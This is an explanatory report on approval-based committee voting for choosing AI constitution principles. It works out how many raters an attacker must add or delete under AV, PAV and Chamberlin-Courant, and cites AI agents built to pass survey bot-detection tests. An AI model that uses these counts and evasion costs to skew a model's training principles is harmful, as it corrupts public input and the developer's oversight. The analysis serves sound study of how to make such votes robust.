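# Adding or deleting raters to steer an approval vote on AI principles, and how hard that is to compute

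## How can AI principles be chosen by approval vote?

An approval vote on AI principles is a procedure for deciding how an AI model should behave. Many people mark which candidate principles they approve, a voting rule uses those marks to select a list of fixed length, and a developer trains the model on that list. The procedure uses methods from social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting. This report calls voters raters and candidates principles. A rater is a person or account whose approvals count, and the set of principles a rater approves is that rater's approval ballot. The selected list is called a committee, a term from elections to boards and parliaments.

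Someone who can add or remove raters may change which principles win without altering any ballots. Voting theorists call this control and have studied it since the early 1990s. For many voting rules, they have proved that working out the best voters to add or remove is computationally hard. That hardness may protect the vote, but the idea is mostly untested for AI principles because developers have hardly ever put principles to a vote.

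Developers call a written set of principles a constitution, and they use it to train AI models. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic published in 2022, a language model compares two responses to the same prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle such as "Choose the response that is most respectful." Developers use many such choices to train a second model to score responses, then use reinforcement learning to shift the first model toward responses with high scores. Schlag (2026) describes a related method for the Swiss model Apertus, in which several other AI models judge its outputs against a written charter. Anthropic has widened its use of constitutions since 2022. According to its *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Claude models also use the constitution to write practice conversations and rank possible responses, both of which can go into training later versions.

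### The Collective Constitutional AI experiment

The main real-world example so far is *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a joint project of Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation. The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults through a survey company to match the population by age, gender, income and geography. They screened out people who had never heard of generative AI, because a pilot without that filter had produced poor data. The participants then used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own.

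The team started the list with 21 statements, seven of them taken from ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution, and asked each participant to cast 30 votes before writing anything new. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Huang and colleagues report an average of 34 votes per person, but dividing the votes by 1,002 people gives 38 (34 is the number of votes per submitted statement). Moderators then cut the list to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and requests that no constitution could fulfil, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". So a few people used their judgement to remove about three quarters of what the public wrote before any voting rule was applied.

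To rank the 275, the team used a measure from Polis called group-aware consensus. The software first places participants on a two-dimensional map according to how they voted and sorts them into clusters, or opinion groups. Here it found two, with 708 and 386 members (somewhat more in total than the 1,002 people in the sample). The score of a statement s is then

GAC(s) = ∏ P(agree | g, s),

where the product runs over the opinion groups g, and P(agree | g, s) is the estimated chance that a random member of group g agrees with s. A statement that one whole group rejects scores 0, however popular it is elsewhere. Scores ran from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70.

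The team wanted the public constitution to contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's existing one, because the training method already worked on a text of that density. It took statements from the top of the ranking until it had 95 ideas, which put the effective threshold at 0.723. That is close to the median, where a fairly small change in the votes could presumably have swapped one statement for another. The team merged overlapping statements and reworded them as instructions to "Choose the response that...". The resulting text has 75 clauses, according to *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), which reuses it to evaluate other models.

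Group-aware consensus multiplies the agreement rates of groups, and the groups themselves depend on everybody's votes. Most of the hardness results below apply instead to Thiele rules, a family of committee rules that give points rater by rater and add them up. Group-aware consensus can reverse the order that a plain count of approvals would give. Suppose everyone in the larger group and 70 percent of the smaller group agree with a statement, which amounts to 89 percent of all raters. The statement scores 1 × 0.70 = 0.70 and is not selected. A statement with 86 percent agreement in both groups scores 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74 and is selected.

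Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in whether they used the public constitution or Anthropic's own. On BBQ, which tests whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question omits the facts needed to answer it, the public model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions. The two models scored almost the same on general knowledge (72.3 and 72.4 percent) and school mathematics (85.6 and 85.2 percent), and people who chatted with both found them about equally helpful. They differed slightly on harmlessness, by a margin that was barely statistically significant, but the table labels that row "harmfulness" while the text treats it as harmlessness, so it is hard to tell which model did better. On a survey-based test of political opinion, the public model matched every US political group slightly less well, by two to three percentage points, apparently because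 it declined to give an opinion more often.

Some differences in the models' behaviour did match differences between their constitutions. The public constitution put more weight on objectivity, and when someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model trained on it laid out the evidence, whereas the other model refused to answer. This is decent evidence that the choice of principles affects how the finished model behaves. It is less clear how much a single principle matters, because the experiment compared two quite different lists that shared roughly half of their concepts. Huang and colleagues also had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution.

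### Has any developer used a committee rule?

Later exercises in public input have moved away from voting on principles. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four responses to each of a series of prompts. A reasoning model ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's written account of how its models should behave, and agreed with the participants about 80 percent of the time. Where they disagreed, a researcher or a model drafted changes to the Spec. OpenAI's internal review adopted some of these changes, deferred others and rejected the rest, and nobody outside the company voted on the wording.

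Anthropic has moved further from the 2024 design. In 2026 it replaced its earlier constitution, a list of standalone principles, with a long explanatory document, arguing that a model needs to understand the reasons behind a rule to apply it well in new situations. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists several Claude models among its authors. Outside experts gave feedback on the text, and Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) reports dialogues with scholars and clergy from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups that might inform later versions. None of these contributions was a vote, and a continuous essay has no separate items for raters to approve.

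Researchers have proposed choosing AI principles by committee vote, but as of late 2026 no developer was publicly known to have chosen its training principles by a Thiele rule. Attacks on such a vote are therefore hypothetical for now, as far as is known. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) includes a partly similar algorithm, which picks up to a set number of principles, such as 30, to reproduce people's recorded choices between pairs of responses. However, those people compare only the responses and never see the principles.

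### Selecting statements as electing a committee

A platform such as Polis has to choose a few statements from hundreds, based mainly on who agreed with what. Halpern, Kehne, Procaccia, Tucker-Foltz and Wüthrich noticed in 2023 that this is the same problem as electing a committee from approval ballots, with statements as the candidates. Lindeboom, Brehm and colleagues (2026) build on their work in *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots* and give two reasons for treating the task as an election. Voting theory offers rules that provably represent the participants in some exact sense, and people may place more trust in a selection procedure they can inspect.

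Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) tested a variant in *Generative Social Choice*. They asked 100 US residents for their views on abortion policy, then had a language model write candidate statements and predict how much each person would agree with each one. A voting procedure then chose five statements. In a second sample of 100 people, 84 said that the statement matched to them captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". The topic was not AI behaviour, and the participants never cast approval ballots on the five statements beforehand, so the trial supports the general approach more than any particular rule.

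Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, explicitly propose choosing a constitution by committee election. In their discussion of fine-tuning and alignment, the candidates are values and the winning committee is the constitution. They object that the 2024 experiment had no formal guarantees and did not use established results on voting, and they recommend drawing on the existing theory of committee elections. They do not say which voting rule to use, which leaves the most consequential choice open, because the rules give different results even in tiny elections.

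Two related proposals concern human feedback, which developers use alongside constitutions or instead of them. Conitzer and colleagues argued in a 2024 position paper that social choice should guide which people give feedback to AI models and how developers combine it, for instance by merging several raters' rankings of the same responses. Peters (2024), in *Proportional Representation for Artificial Intelligence*, replies that merging the rankings one prompt at a time lets the same majority win every time. If 60 percent of raters dislike emojis and 40 percent enjoy them, every merged ranking will disfavour emojis. Peters would keep track of each rater across prompts and use a rule that Phragmén devised in the 1890s, so that the merged rankings would favour emojis on about 40 percent of prompts. Phragmén's rule is not a Thiele rule either, but the Thiele rules also differ from each other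 in how far they let the same majority win every time.

The committee model simplifies by assuming that each rater has a view on every principle. In the 2024 experiment, participants voted on average on at most about a seventh of the 275 statements. The model also treats a constitution as a set of principles that can be judged separately. In *Beyond Preferences* (2026), participants showed little preference between two constitutions when they judged the principles individually, but clearly preferred one when they read each constitution as a whole. Approval ballots on individual principles cannot record that kind of preference.

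The number of principles doesn't have to be fixed in advance, either. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) study rules that accept every option approved by at least a given fraction of voters, so all of the options may pass, or none. They prove that, under a few mild conditions such as treating all voters alike, these threshold rules are the only ones in which whether an option passes doesn't depend on the other options. A developer who chooses principles this way loses control over the length of the constitution, which Huang and colleagues wanted to hold constant.

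### Thiele rules

The Danish astronomer Thorvald Thiele proposed the family of rules that bears his name in the 1890s. Write A_i for the ballot of rater i, and let W be a possible committee of k principles. Rater i approves |A_i ∩ W| of its members. A Thiele rule has a function ω that converts this number into points, with ω(0) = 0, and the score of the committee is the sum over all raters:

score(W) = Σ_i ω(|A_i ∩ W|).

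The committee with the highest score wins, and there can be ties. Thiele rules differ only in ω, and three choices of ω matter most.

Approval voting, or AV, sets ω(u) = u. A rater who approves three members of a committee gives that committee three points. A committee's score is the total number of approvals its members receive, so the k most approved principles win.

Proportional approval voting (PAV) sets ω(u) = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/u. A rater's first approved principle in the committee adds one point to the committee's score, the second adds half a point and the third adds a third of a point. Smaller groups have a better chance because each further principle from a group that already has some in the committee adds less. Theorists value PAV for its proportionality guarantees, which ensure that a large enough group of like-minded raters gets its share of the places.

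The Chamberlin-Courant rule (CC) sets ω(u) = 1 for every u ≥ 1, so a rater who approves one principle in the committee counts as much as a rater who approves five. A committee's score is the number of raters who approve at least one of its principles, and the rule is meant to leave as few raters as possible with no principle they approve.

Suppose that eight raters vote on three principles for a committee of k = 2. Six raters approve {a, b}, which might be two principles about politeness, and the other two approve only {c}, which might be about citing sources. There are three possible committees:

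| Committee | AV score | PAV score | CC score |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | 6 × 2 = 12 | 6 × 1.5 = 9 | 6 |
| {a, c} | 6 + 2 = 8 | 6 + 2 = 8 | 6 + 2 = 8 |
| {b, c} | 6 + 2 = 8 | 6 + 2 = 8 | 6 + 2 = 8 |

AV picks {a, b} by a wide margin. PAV also picks {a, b}, but only by 9 points to 8, since two of the eight raters are too few to win one of the two places. CC picks c together with either a or b, and those two committees tie. With the same ballots, the scoring function therefore determines whether c, the principle about sources, enters the constitution. An adversary who wants c in the committee also starts much closer to success under PAV than under AV, because the margin is smaller.

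Each Thiele rule also has a sequential version, which fills the committee one principle at a time, always adding the one that raises the score most and never removing any. In the eight-rater election, sequential PAV begins with a or b, since each adds 6 points and c adds only 2. If it begins with a, then b would add half a point from each of six raters, 3 in all, and c would still add 2, so b comes next and the result is {a, b}, the same as before. Sequential CC also begins with a or b. If it begins with a, it adds c next, because the six raters who approve b already have a, so b would add nothing. For AV, the sequential version always gives the same result as the original, except for ties, because the points a principle adds do not depend on what is already in the committee.

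With the other two rules, the sequential shortcut can miss the best committee. Suppose one rater approves {a}, two approve {a, c}, two approve {b, c} and one approves {b}. Under CC with k = 2, the best committee is {a, b}, because each of the six raters approves at least one of its principles. Sequential CC starts with c, which has the most supporters at four, and adding either a or b then covers only one more rater, for a total of five. Lindeboom and colleagues cite a proof that sequential CC always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best possible score. Sequential rules are still worth treating as voting rules in their own right, because a developer who adopts one is committed to the committee it produces, even if a better one exists.

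### Polynomial time, NP-hardness and coNP-hardness

There are more than 10⁷⁵ ways to choose a committee of 95 items from 275, too many for any computer to score one by one. AV avoids this search because counting the approvals for each principle and sorting the totals is enough to find a winning committee. This method runs in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input, such as its square or cube. The cube of 275 is about 21 million, and a laptop can do that many steps almost instantly. A method whose work doubles with every additional principle would need about 6 × 10⁸² steps for 275 principles. Polynomial time is the usual formal definition of "fast", although a method with a high enough power can be slow in practice.

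Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for CC, and there is good reason to doubt that one exists. Consider the yes-or-no question of whether some committee of k principles gives at least x raters a principle they approve. Finding such a committee may take a long search, but anyone who has one can quickly prove that the answer is yes, because checking it only requires counting the raters who approve at least one of its principles. NP is the class of questions for which a yes has a short proof of this kind. It contains thousands of problems from scheduling, routing and logic that people have tried for decades to solve fast.

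A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would give polynomial-time methods for every problem in NP. To prove that a new problem is NP-hard, one shows how to translate each instance of a known NP-hard problem into an instance of the new one in polynomial time. For CC, the known problem can be set cover, which asks whether k sets from a given collection together contain every element. The translation turns each element into a rater and each set into a principle, and a rater approves a principle when the element belongs to the set. Then k sets can cover every element exactly when some committee of k principles includes at least one principle that each rater approves, so a fast method for CC would also solve set cover fast. Finding the best PAV committee is NP-hard too. Lindeboom and colleagues also cite a result that no polynomial-time method can guarantee more than a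 fraction 1 − 1/e of the best CC score unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem in NP can be solved in polynomial time. Most computer scientists doubt that P = NP, but the question is open.

For some questions, a no seems easier to prove than a yes. One example is whether {a, b} is a winning committee under PAV, which means that no other committee scores higher. A single higher-scoring committee proves a no, but proving a yes seems to require ruling out every other committee. There are only two others in the eight-rater election, but with 95 places and 275 principles there are the 10⁷⁵ mentioned earlier. The questions for which a no has a short proof form the class coNP, and a problem is coNP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in that class. Assuming that P and NP differ, no polynomial-time method can solve an NP-hard or coNP-hard problem.

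An attacker on a PAV or CC vote can face two computational difficulties. The attacker has to search for a set of raters whose addition makes the attack succeed, and NP-hardness usually comes from searches of this kind. Confirming that the attack has worked may also require showing that the target principle belongs to every winning committee, which is a claim about all the committees at once.

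## What counts as steering the vote by adding or deleting raters?

Under the standard definition, an attack on the vote succeeds only if the target principle ends up in every winning committee. *Complexity of Manipulating and Controlling Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (Yang, 2023) adapted this definition to committees from earlier work on single-winner elections. The attacker is an "external agent", possibly the person who runs the election.

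### The control problems

In constructive control by adding voters, the attacker starts from a set of principles, the registered ballots V, which count in any case, and a pool U of further ballots that could be brought in. The committee size is k, the target set J contains between one and k principles, and the budget ℓ is the largest number of raters the attacker may add. The problem is then a yes-or-no question:

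Is there a subset U′ ⊆ U, with |U′| ≤ ℓ, such that J ⊆ W for every committee W that wins when the ballots in V and U′ are counted together?

In control by deleting voters, the attacker removes a set V′ ⊆ V of at most ℓ ballots. The attack succeeds if J lies in every winning committee of the remaining election.

The word "every" is there because of ties. An attacker may not know how the developer will break a tie, or the developer may break it at random, so the attacker can rely only on a result that holds in all winning committees. Some theorists use a looser standard. *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (2026) defines constructive control for single-winner elections so that a tie for first place is enough.

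Yang's companion paper *On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2023) covers the destructive versions. The attacker has the same moves but wants to keep every target principle out of every winning committee W, so that J ∩ W = ∅ for each W. A principle can also be in some winning committees but not others. In the eight-rater election, CC gives a tie between {a, c} and {b, c}, so a is in only one of the two winning committees. Adding one rater who approves only a would put a in every winning committee, and adding one who approves only b instead would keep a out of all of them.

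Control differs from manipulation, in which raters misreport what they approve, and from bribery, in which an attacker gets existing raters to change their ballots.

Theorists classify voting rules by how they withstand each type of control, and *Sincere-Strategy Preference-Based Approval Voting Fully Resists Constructive Control* (Erdélyi, Nowak and Rothe, 2008) sets out the usual four terms. A rule is immune if the attack can never succeed in any election. AV, for instance, is immune to constructive control by adding candidates, because a new principle can take an old one's place on the committee but can't move a losing principle onto it. A rule is susceptible if the attack can succeed in at least one election. A susceptible rule is resistant if it is NP-hard to decide whether the attack can succeed in a given election, and vulnerable if a polynomial-time method can decide it. An attacker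 may still succeed against a resistant rule, because resistance describes only the difficulty of the computation.

### Forcing a principle into the eight-rater committee

In the eight-rater election, six raters approve {a, b}, two approve only {c}, and k = 2. Suppose the attacker wants c, the principle about citing sources, in every winning committee. The attacker can add x raters who approve only c, or delete y of the six who approve {a, b}. Since a and b have the same supporters, {a, c} and {b, c} always have equal scores, and both must beat {a, b} for the attack to succeed.

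| Rule and attack | Score of {a, b} | Score of {a, c} and of {b, c} | c is in every winning committee when | Raters needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAV, adding | 9 | 8 + x | x > 1 | 2 |
| AV, adding | 12 | 8 + x | x > 4 | 5 |
| PAV, deleting | 9 − 1.5y | 8 − y | y > 2 | 3 |
| AV, deleting | 12 − 2y | 8 − y | y > 4 | 5 |

Under PAV, adding one rater brings all three committees to 9 points, which is not enough because {a, b} still ties for the win. Adding a second puts the other two committees ahead of {a, b}, 10 to 9. Deleting raters is slower because each deleted ballot takes 1.5 points from {a, b} and 1 point from each of the other two, closing the gap by half a point. After two deletions all three committees have 6 points, and after three the other two lead {a, b} by 5 to 4.5.

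Under AV, principles a and b have six approvals each and c has two. Adding four raters can produce a three-way tie, and a fifth gives c seven approvals and the win. Deletion also takes five raters, leaving three, two of whom approve c.

Under CC, c is already in both winning committees, so only someone who wants c out has a reason to add or delete raters. Deleting raters can't force c out. Even without c's two supporters, the three committees tie at 6 points, because each gives all six remaining raters something they approve. Adding raters works, but it takes six, three who approve only a and three who approve only b. Then {a, b} has 12 points and the other two committees have 11 each. The difficulty of changing the result for these eight ballots therefore depends on the rule and on whether the attacker wants c in or out.

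### Who could do this to a vote on AI principles?

Erdélyi and colleagues compare adding voters to get-out-the-vote drives and deleting them to disenfranchisement. In a vote on AI principles, the equivalents are recruitment and quality control, and the developer normally runs both or pays a vendor to. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) describes how the organiser of a vote on Polis, the platform used in the 2024 experiment, decides who hears about it and whether participants have to authenticate themselves. To steer the result, a developer could recruit from one pool of people rather than another, or drop raters as "low-quality" after seeing their ballots. It would be choosing among ballots that real people had cast, as in the formal problems.

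An organised group, such as a campaign or a professional association, can add raters but cannot delete any. Its pool U consists of its real supporters, with whatever other opinions they hold. Suppose everyone the group can mobilise for c also approves a. Under PAV, adding two such raters only ties {a, b} and {a, c} at 11 points. The group needs three, which gives {a, c} 12.5 points and {a, b} 12. Under AV it still needs five.

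An outsider with fake raters writes their ballots, so the pool effectively contains unlimited copies of every possible ballot. This also changes how hard the best attack is to compute. The attacker would submit ballots for {c}.

Paid respondents make it harder to distinguish real raters from fake ones. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports evidence of a global industry of people who fill in surveys for money. They swap advice on social networks, and some buy and sell worker accounts for Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. If an attacker hired them, the ballots would come from real people voting as instructed.

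### The price of an extra rater

Honest raters are not very expensive. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) describes three consultations with the US public about how AI assistants should handle medical advice, wars and vaccines. Recruiting more than 1,500 people for each consultation cost roughly $10,000, or less than $7 a person. Professional annotators cost more. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), a vendor supplied 3,603 people in five countries at $28 to $90 an hour.

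Fake raters may be far cheaper than real ones. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that answers online surveys as an invented person. It passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 trials of the attention checks that researchers use to catch careless or automated respondents. Westwood then looked at seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, which had an average of 1,599 respondents. He calculated that 10 to 52 fake responses, depending on the poll, would have changed which candidate was ahead. Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) puts the cost at five cents per response, so 52 responses would have cost $2.60.

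The numbers are small partly because the polls were so close, and nobody inserted fake responses into them. Westwood acknowledges that an attacker would also need accounts on a survey panel and would have to be sampled. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that completing a survey is much easier than keeping up a believable account on a platform that tracks its members' devices and behaviour over time, and that Westwood never tested the second. One of the five authors works for the survey platform Prolific and another used to advise it, and the journal rejected their letter. The objection still seems right to me about the five-cent figure, which leaves out the cost of getting onto a panel.

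Later measurements give each side some support. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 detection tests and kept the five that caught AI agents while rarely flagging people. Only 2.4 percent of 211 people who took the survey in person failed at least one of these. Across seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6 percent on Prolific to 41 percent in a Mechanical Turk sample, although some who failed may have been people who looked up or pasted in answers. For *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) recruited the 7,434 people who rated their approval of AI responses through Prolific, so studies of this kind don't necessarily use the platforms with the highest failure rates.

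The tests caught every agent whose designer didn't know what the tests were, except in some runs where a human helped. One agent, whose designer knew the tests fully, was never caught. It cost $6.23 per survey, while participants earned $1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such an agent is too slow and costly to make money, but someone who wants to change a constitution doesn't need to make money. At $6.23 each, 52 fake raters would cost about $324.

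Real raters may also have an AI model answer for them. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45 percent of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. This is weak evidence about approval ballots, which need only clicks. Using a model this way also isn't control in the formal sense, because no raters are added or deleted.

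### How filtering changes a result

The best evidence on deletion comes from an opinion survey of 11,114 US respondents taken just after the 2024 election. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) applied three quality filters to the same respondents. Trap questions, such as whether people used an invented social network, removed 18 percent. A commercial screening system would have removed 48 percent, and requiring a match in a voter database removed 64 percent. Without a filter, Donald Trump and Kamala Harris were tied. After Mercer reweighted each filtered sample to match the population, Harris led by 3, 6 and 7 points respectively.

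Anyone who computed all four results before choosing a filter could have picked the result they preferred and given a respectable reason for it, though Mercer was not trying to favour either candidate. Matching respondents against the voter database made the data slightly worse, mainly because it removed honest people who would not give their names and addresses. Two of the three filters also removed a larger share of respondents than the three in eight that the PAV attack requires, so deleting many respondents need not look suspicious in itself.

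Filtering out careless respondents shifts results even when everyone removed really was careless, because bogus answers do not cancel out. In Mercer's sample, the most careless respondents favoured Trump by about 30 points, perhaps because they tended to name whoever had won. Some careless ballots would not affect a vote on principles, though. Under a Thiele rule, a rater who approves everything gives ω(k) points to every committee, so deleting that rater does not change the outcome.

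Organisers can also filter raters before anyone votes, as the 2024 experiment did. For a vote on proposals to improve workers' lives, *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) admitted only Prolific members with at least a year of work experience and an approval rating above 95 percent on the platform. It is harder to steer the result with filters like these, because the organiser has not yet seen the ballots, but they still limit whose opinions can count.

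Developers sometimes remove disagreement from preference data. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a dataset for training models that score responses, dropped 15 percent of its samples because annotators could not agree on which output was better. Dropping comparisons can silence a minority in much the same way as deleting raters. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that preference annotation usually has no "true label", because annotators may legitimately want different things. A careless rater can therefore look the same as one who disagrees.

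Outsiders can rarely check any of this. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviewed the public documentation of six model families, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, and found limited detail on how developers select annotators and poor documentation of how they filter the data.

### What the formal model assumes

In the formal problems, the attacker knows every ballot. Erdélyi and colleagues defend this as realistic for some small elections, and add that a problem hard with full knowledge is at least as hard with less. A developer who has collected the ballots knows them all. Other attackers may know many of them too, because Polis organisers can publish anonymised votes, and Gelauff obtained usable data from 271 conversations this way. An attacker who has to guess needs some margin for error. If seven raters rather than six approve {a, b}, adding five supporters of c produces only a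 tie under AV.

Nobody else reacts in this model, either. In practice, supporters of a and b might notice the campaign for c and bring in friends. The attacker would then need one more supporter of c for each new {a, b} ballot under AV, or for every two under PAV.

Finally, the attacker has a fixed budget, and every rater added or deleted uses the same amount of it. *Coalition Tactics* (2026), which studies parliamentary elections, instead gives each voter a separate cost and limits the total. That fits an outsider better, since an account on a well-guarded platform presumably costs more than one on Mechanical Turk. For a developer, deleting a rater is easy, but it requires a reason to give, such as a quality rule. The formal attacker may delete any ℓ raters, whereas a quality rule removes everyone who fails it, including supporters of the principle the developer wants to win.

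## How many raters must be added or deleted to change the committee?

In the eight-rater election, every successful attack needed between two and six raters, so the choice of rule made only a modest difference. In a larger vote, the choice of rule can change the number of raters needed by a factor of ten, or even a thousand. The following example and the other figures in this section without a source are this report's own calculations.

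### A thousand real raters and a bloc of fake ones

Suppose that 1,000 real raters all approve the same ten principles and the committee has k = 10 seats. An attacker adds ℓ fake raters, who all approve ten other principles.

Under AV, each of the original ten principles has 1,000 approvals and each of the attacker's ten has ℓ, the number of fake raters. The attacker wins no seats with 999 fake raters, forces a twenty-way tie with 1,000, and wins all ten seats with 1,001.

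Under PAV, a committee with x of the attacker's principles and 10 − x of the original ones scores

1,000 × (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/(10 − x)) + ℓ × (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/x).

Consider what happens when the attacker's share of the committee grows from x − 1 seats to x. Each fake rater adds 1/x of a point. Each real rater goes from 11 − x approved principles to 10 − x, which costs 1/(11 − x) of a point. The attacker therefore wins the x-th seat when

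ℓ/x > 1,000/(11 − x).

As x grows, the left side shrinks and the right side grows, so every seat costs more than the one before.

| Seats for the attacker | Fake raters under AV | Fake raters under PAV |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,001 | 101 |
| 2 | 1,001 | 223 |
| 3 | 1,001 | 376 |
| 5 | 1,001 | 834 |
| 6 | 1,001 | 1,201 |
| 8 | 1,001 | 2,667 |
| 10 | 1,001 | 10,001 |

Which rule is safer depends on the size of the attack. With 300 fake raters, the attacker gets two seats under PAV and none under AV. With 1,001, the attacker gets five seats under PAV and the whole constitution under AV.

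The PAV column follows the D'Hondt method, which more than 40 countries used for their parliaments in 2016. Brill, Laslier and Skowron (2016), in *Multiwinner Approval Rules as Apportionment Methods*, proved that PAV hands out seats exactly as D'Hondt does when raters split into blocs with separate lists, as here. *Consistent Approval-Based Multi-Winner Rules* (2017) derives the same seat-by-seat comparison and shows that PAV is the only rule in a family including all the Thiele rules that matches D'Hondt in this way. Rearranging the condition above gives ℓ/(1,000 + ℓ) > x/11, so x seats take more than x/11 of all raters, real and fake. Janson (2018), in *Thresholds quantifying proportionality criteria for election methods*, proved more generally that under PAV, a group that votes for the same list is sure of x seats once it exceeds x/(k + 1) of the electorate, whatever everyone else approves.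 Under AV the threshold is one half for any number of seats.

If the fake raters approve all ten of their principles, the attacker can't control which of the ten get onto the committee. An attacker who wants two particular principles should have the fake raters approve only those two, which still takes 223 fake raters.

Under CC, a committee fully covers each real rater if it contains any one of the original ten principles, so a few fake raters can change the other nine seats. One fake rater who approves a single new principle forces it onto the committee. A committee with that principle and at least one of the original ten covers 1,001 raters, and no committee without it covers more than 1,000. Nine fake raters, each approving a different new principle, can therefore fill nine seats. Changing the tenth seat takes far more fake raters, because a committee with none of the original principles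 covers none of the 1,000 real raters. Each of the ten new principles would then need 1,001 fake raters, or 10,010 in total. The fake raters also can't all approve the same ten principles, because CC would then guarantee them only one seat, however many of them there were.

An attacker may care more about removing a principle than adding one. In the example, removing one under PAV takes no more fake raters than adding one. Suppose 100 fake raters approve only a new principle, b, and one more approves b and nine of the original ten. Then b wins a seat, and the original principle that the last rater left out loses its seat.

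### A limit that holds for any ballots

Real people never agree as neatly as these 1,000 do. But for PAV and CC, the number of fake raters needed to force a principle in has an upper limit that doesn't depend on what the real raters approve. If there are n real raters and more than n/k fake raters approve only principle c, then c is in every winning committee.

To see why, suppose that a committee W wins and doesn't include c. Define a member's marginal contribution as the number of points W would lose if that member were removed and not replaced. Consider a real rater who approves j members of W, with j at least 1. Under PAV, removing any one of them would reduce the score by 1/j, so the rater adds 1/j to each of j marginal contributions, or 1 in total. Under CC, the rater adds 1 in total if j = 1 and nothing if j is larger, because another approved principle would remain. Fake raters add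 nothing, since they approve only c. The k marginal contributions therefore sum to at most n, so at least one member contributes n/k or less. If c replaces that member, the committee loses at most n/k points and gains one point from each fake rater, and there are more than n/k fake raters. The new committee scores higher than W, so W can't have won.

Aziz, Brill and colleagues (2014) use essentially this argument in *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* to prove that PAV never ignores a large enough group. They had real groups in mind, but the proof doesn't depend on the groups being real.

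For AV, the argument gives a much weaker limit. Removing a member always lowers the score by a full point for each rater who approves it, so a rater who approves j members accounts for j points, and j can be as large as k. The contributions can then sum to nk, and even the weakest member may contribute n. It follows only that more than n fake raters are enough, and the example with 1,001 shows that no smaller number works for every set of ballots. On many ballots far fewer are enough, because the number needed depends on how much support the principle already has. A principle that is one approval short of the last seat needs only two more supporters to win it outright.

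Other Thiele rules fall in between. In each rule, a rater's j-th approved principle adds w_j points, where w_1 = 1 and w_j never increases with j. By Janson's formula for a single seat, the number of fake raters needed is more than nM/k, where M is the largest value of j × w_j for j up to k. M is 1 for PAV and CC, and k for AV. If the j-th principle adds 1/√j points, M is √k.

The n/k limit also holds for sequential CC, because a rater stops adding to scores once the rule picks a principle they approve. Sequential PAV can require more added raters. If c never gets in, every principle that does must have scored at least as much as c when the rule picked it. One real rater can supply at most 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/k points over the whole count, so adding more raters than n/k times that sum always gets c in.

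Sequential PAV, however, can let a group win an extra seat by having its members approve different sets of candidates. Janson repeats an example from Tenow with three seats and 50 voters, of whom 37 support A, B and C and 13 support K, L and M. If all 37 approve their three candidates, they get two seats. They get all three if one of them approves only A, nine approve A and B, nine approve A and C, nine approve only B and nine approve only C. A wins first with 19 votes, and B and C then have 13.5 points each against 13 for the other side. PAV proper would have guaranteed the 13 a seat, since they are more than a quarter of the voters. The plan fails if two of the 13 also approve B, because B then wins first and the larger group gets only two seats. An attacker who writes the fake ballots can at least coordinate how the larger group splits its approvals, which is difficult for a real movement.

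### Eleven raters for one principle in 95

The Collective Constitutional AI experiment had 1,002 participants and selected 95 ideas. It did not use a Thiele rule, but if a developer ran PAV or CC on a vote of that size, 11 fake raters who approve only the same principle would always be enough to get it selected, even if every real participant disliked it, because 1,002/95 is about 10.5. They would cost about $69 at $6.23 each, the cost of the survey-taking agent that passed every detection test. Sequential PAV would require at most 55 fake raters, and AV could require as many as 1,003.

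Controlling one principle in 95 may not change the model's behaviour much, and controlling more principles requires more fake raters. By Janson's threshold, an attacker needs at most 117 fake raters to elect ten chosen principles under PAV. To guarantee a majority of the constitution, 48 principles, the attacker needs 1,003, one more than the number of real participants.

The fake ballots also have to approve only the target principle. Suppose the attacker disguises them by adding nine popular principles that win anyway. Each fake rater then adds only a tenth of a point for the target under PAV and nothing under CC, but still a full point under AV. Ballots with a single approval may look odd next to ballots with dozens, so an attack with 11 fake raters would be fairly conspicuous. If the attacker can tell which principles have no chance of winning, padding the ballots with those would take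 fewer fake raters than padding them with popular ones.

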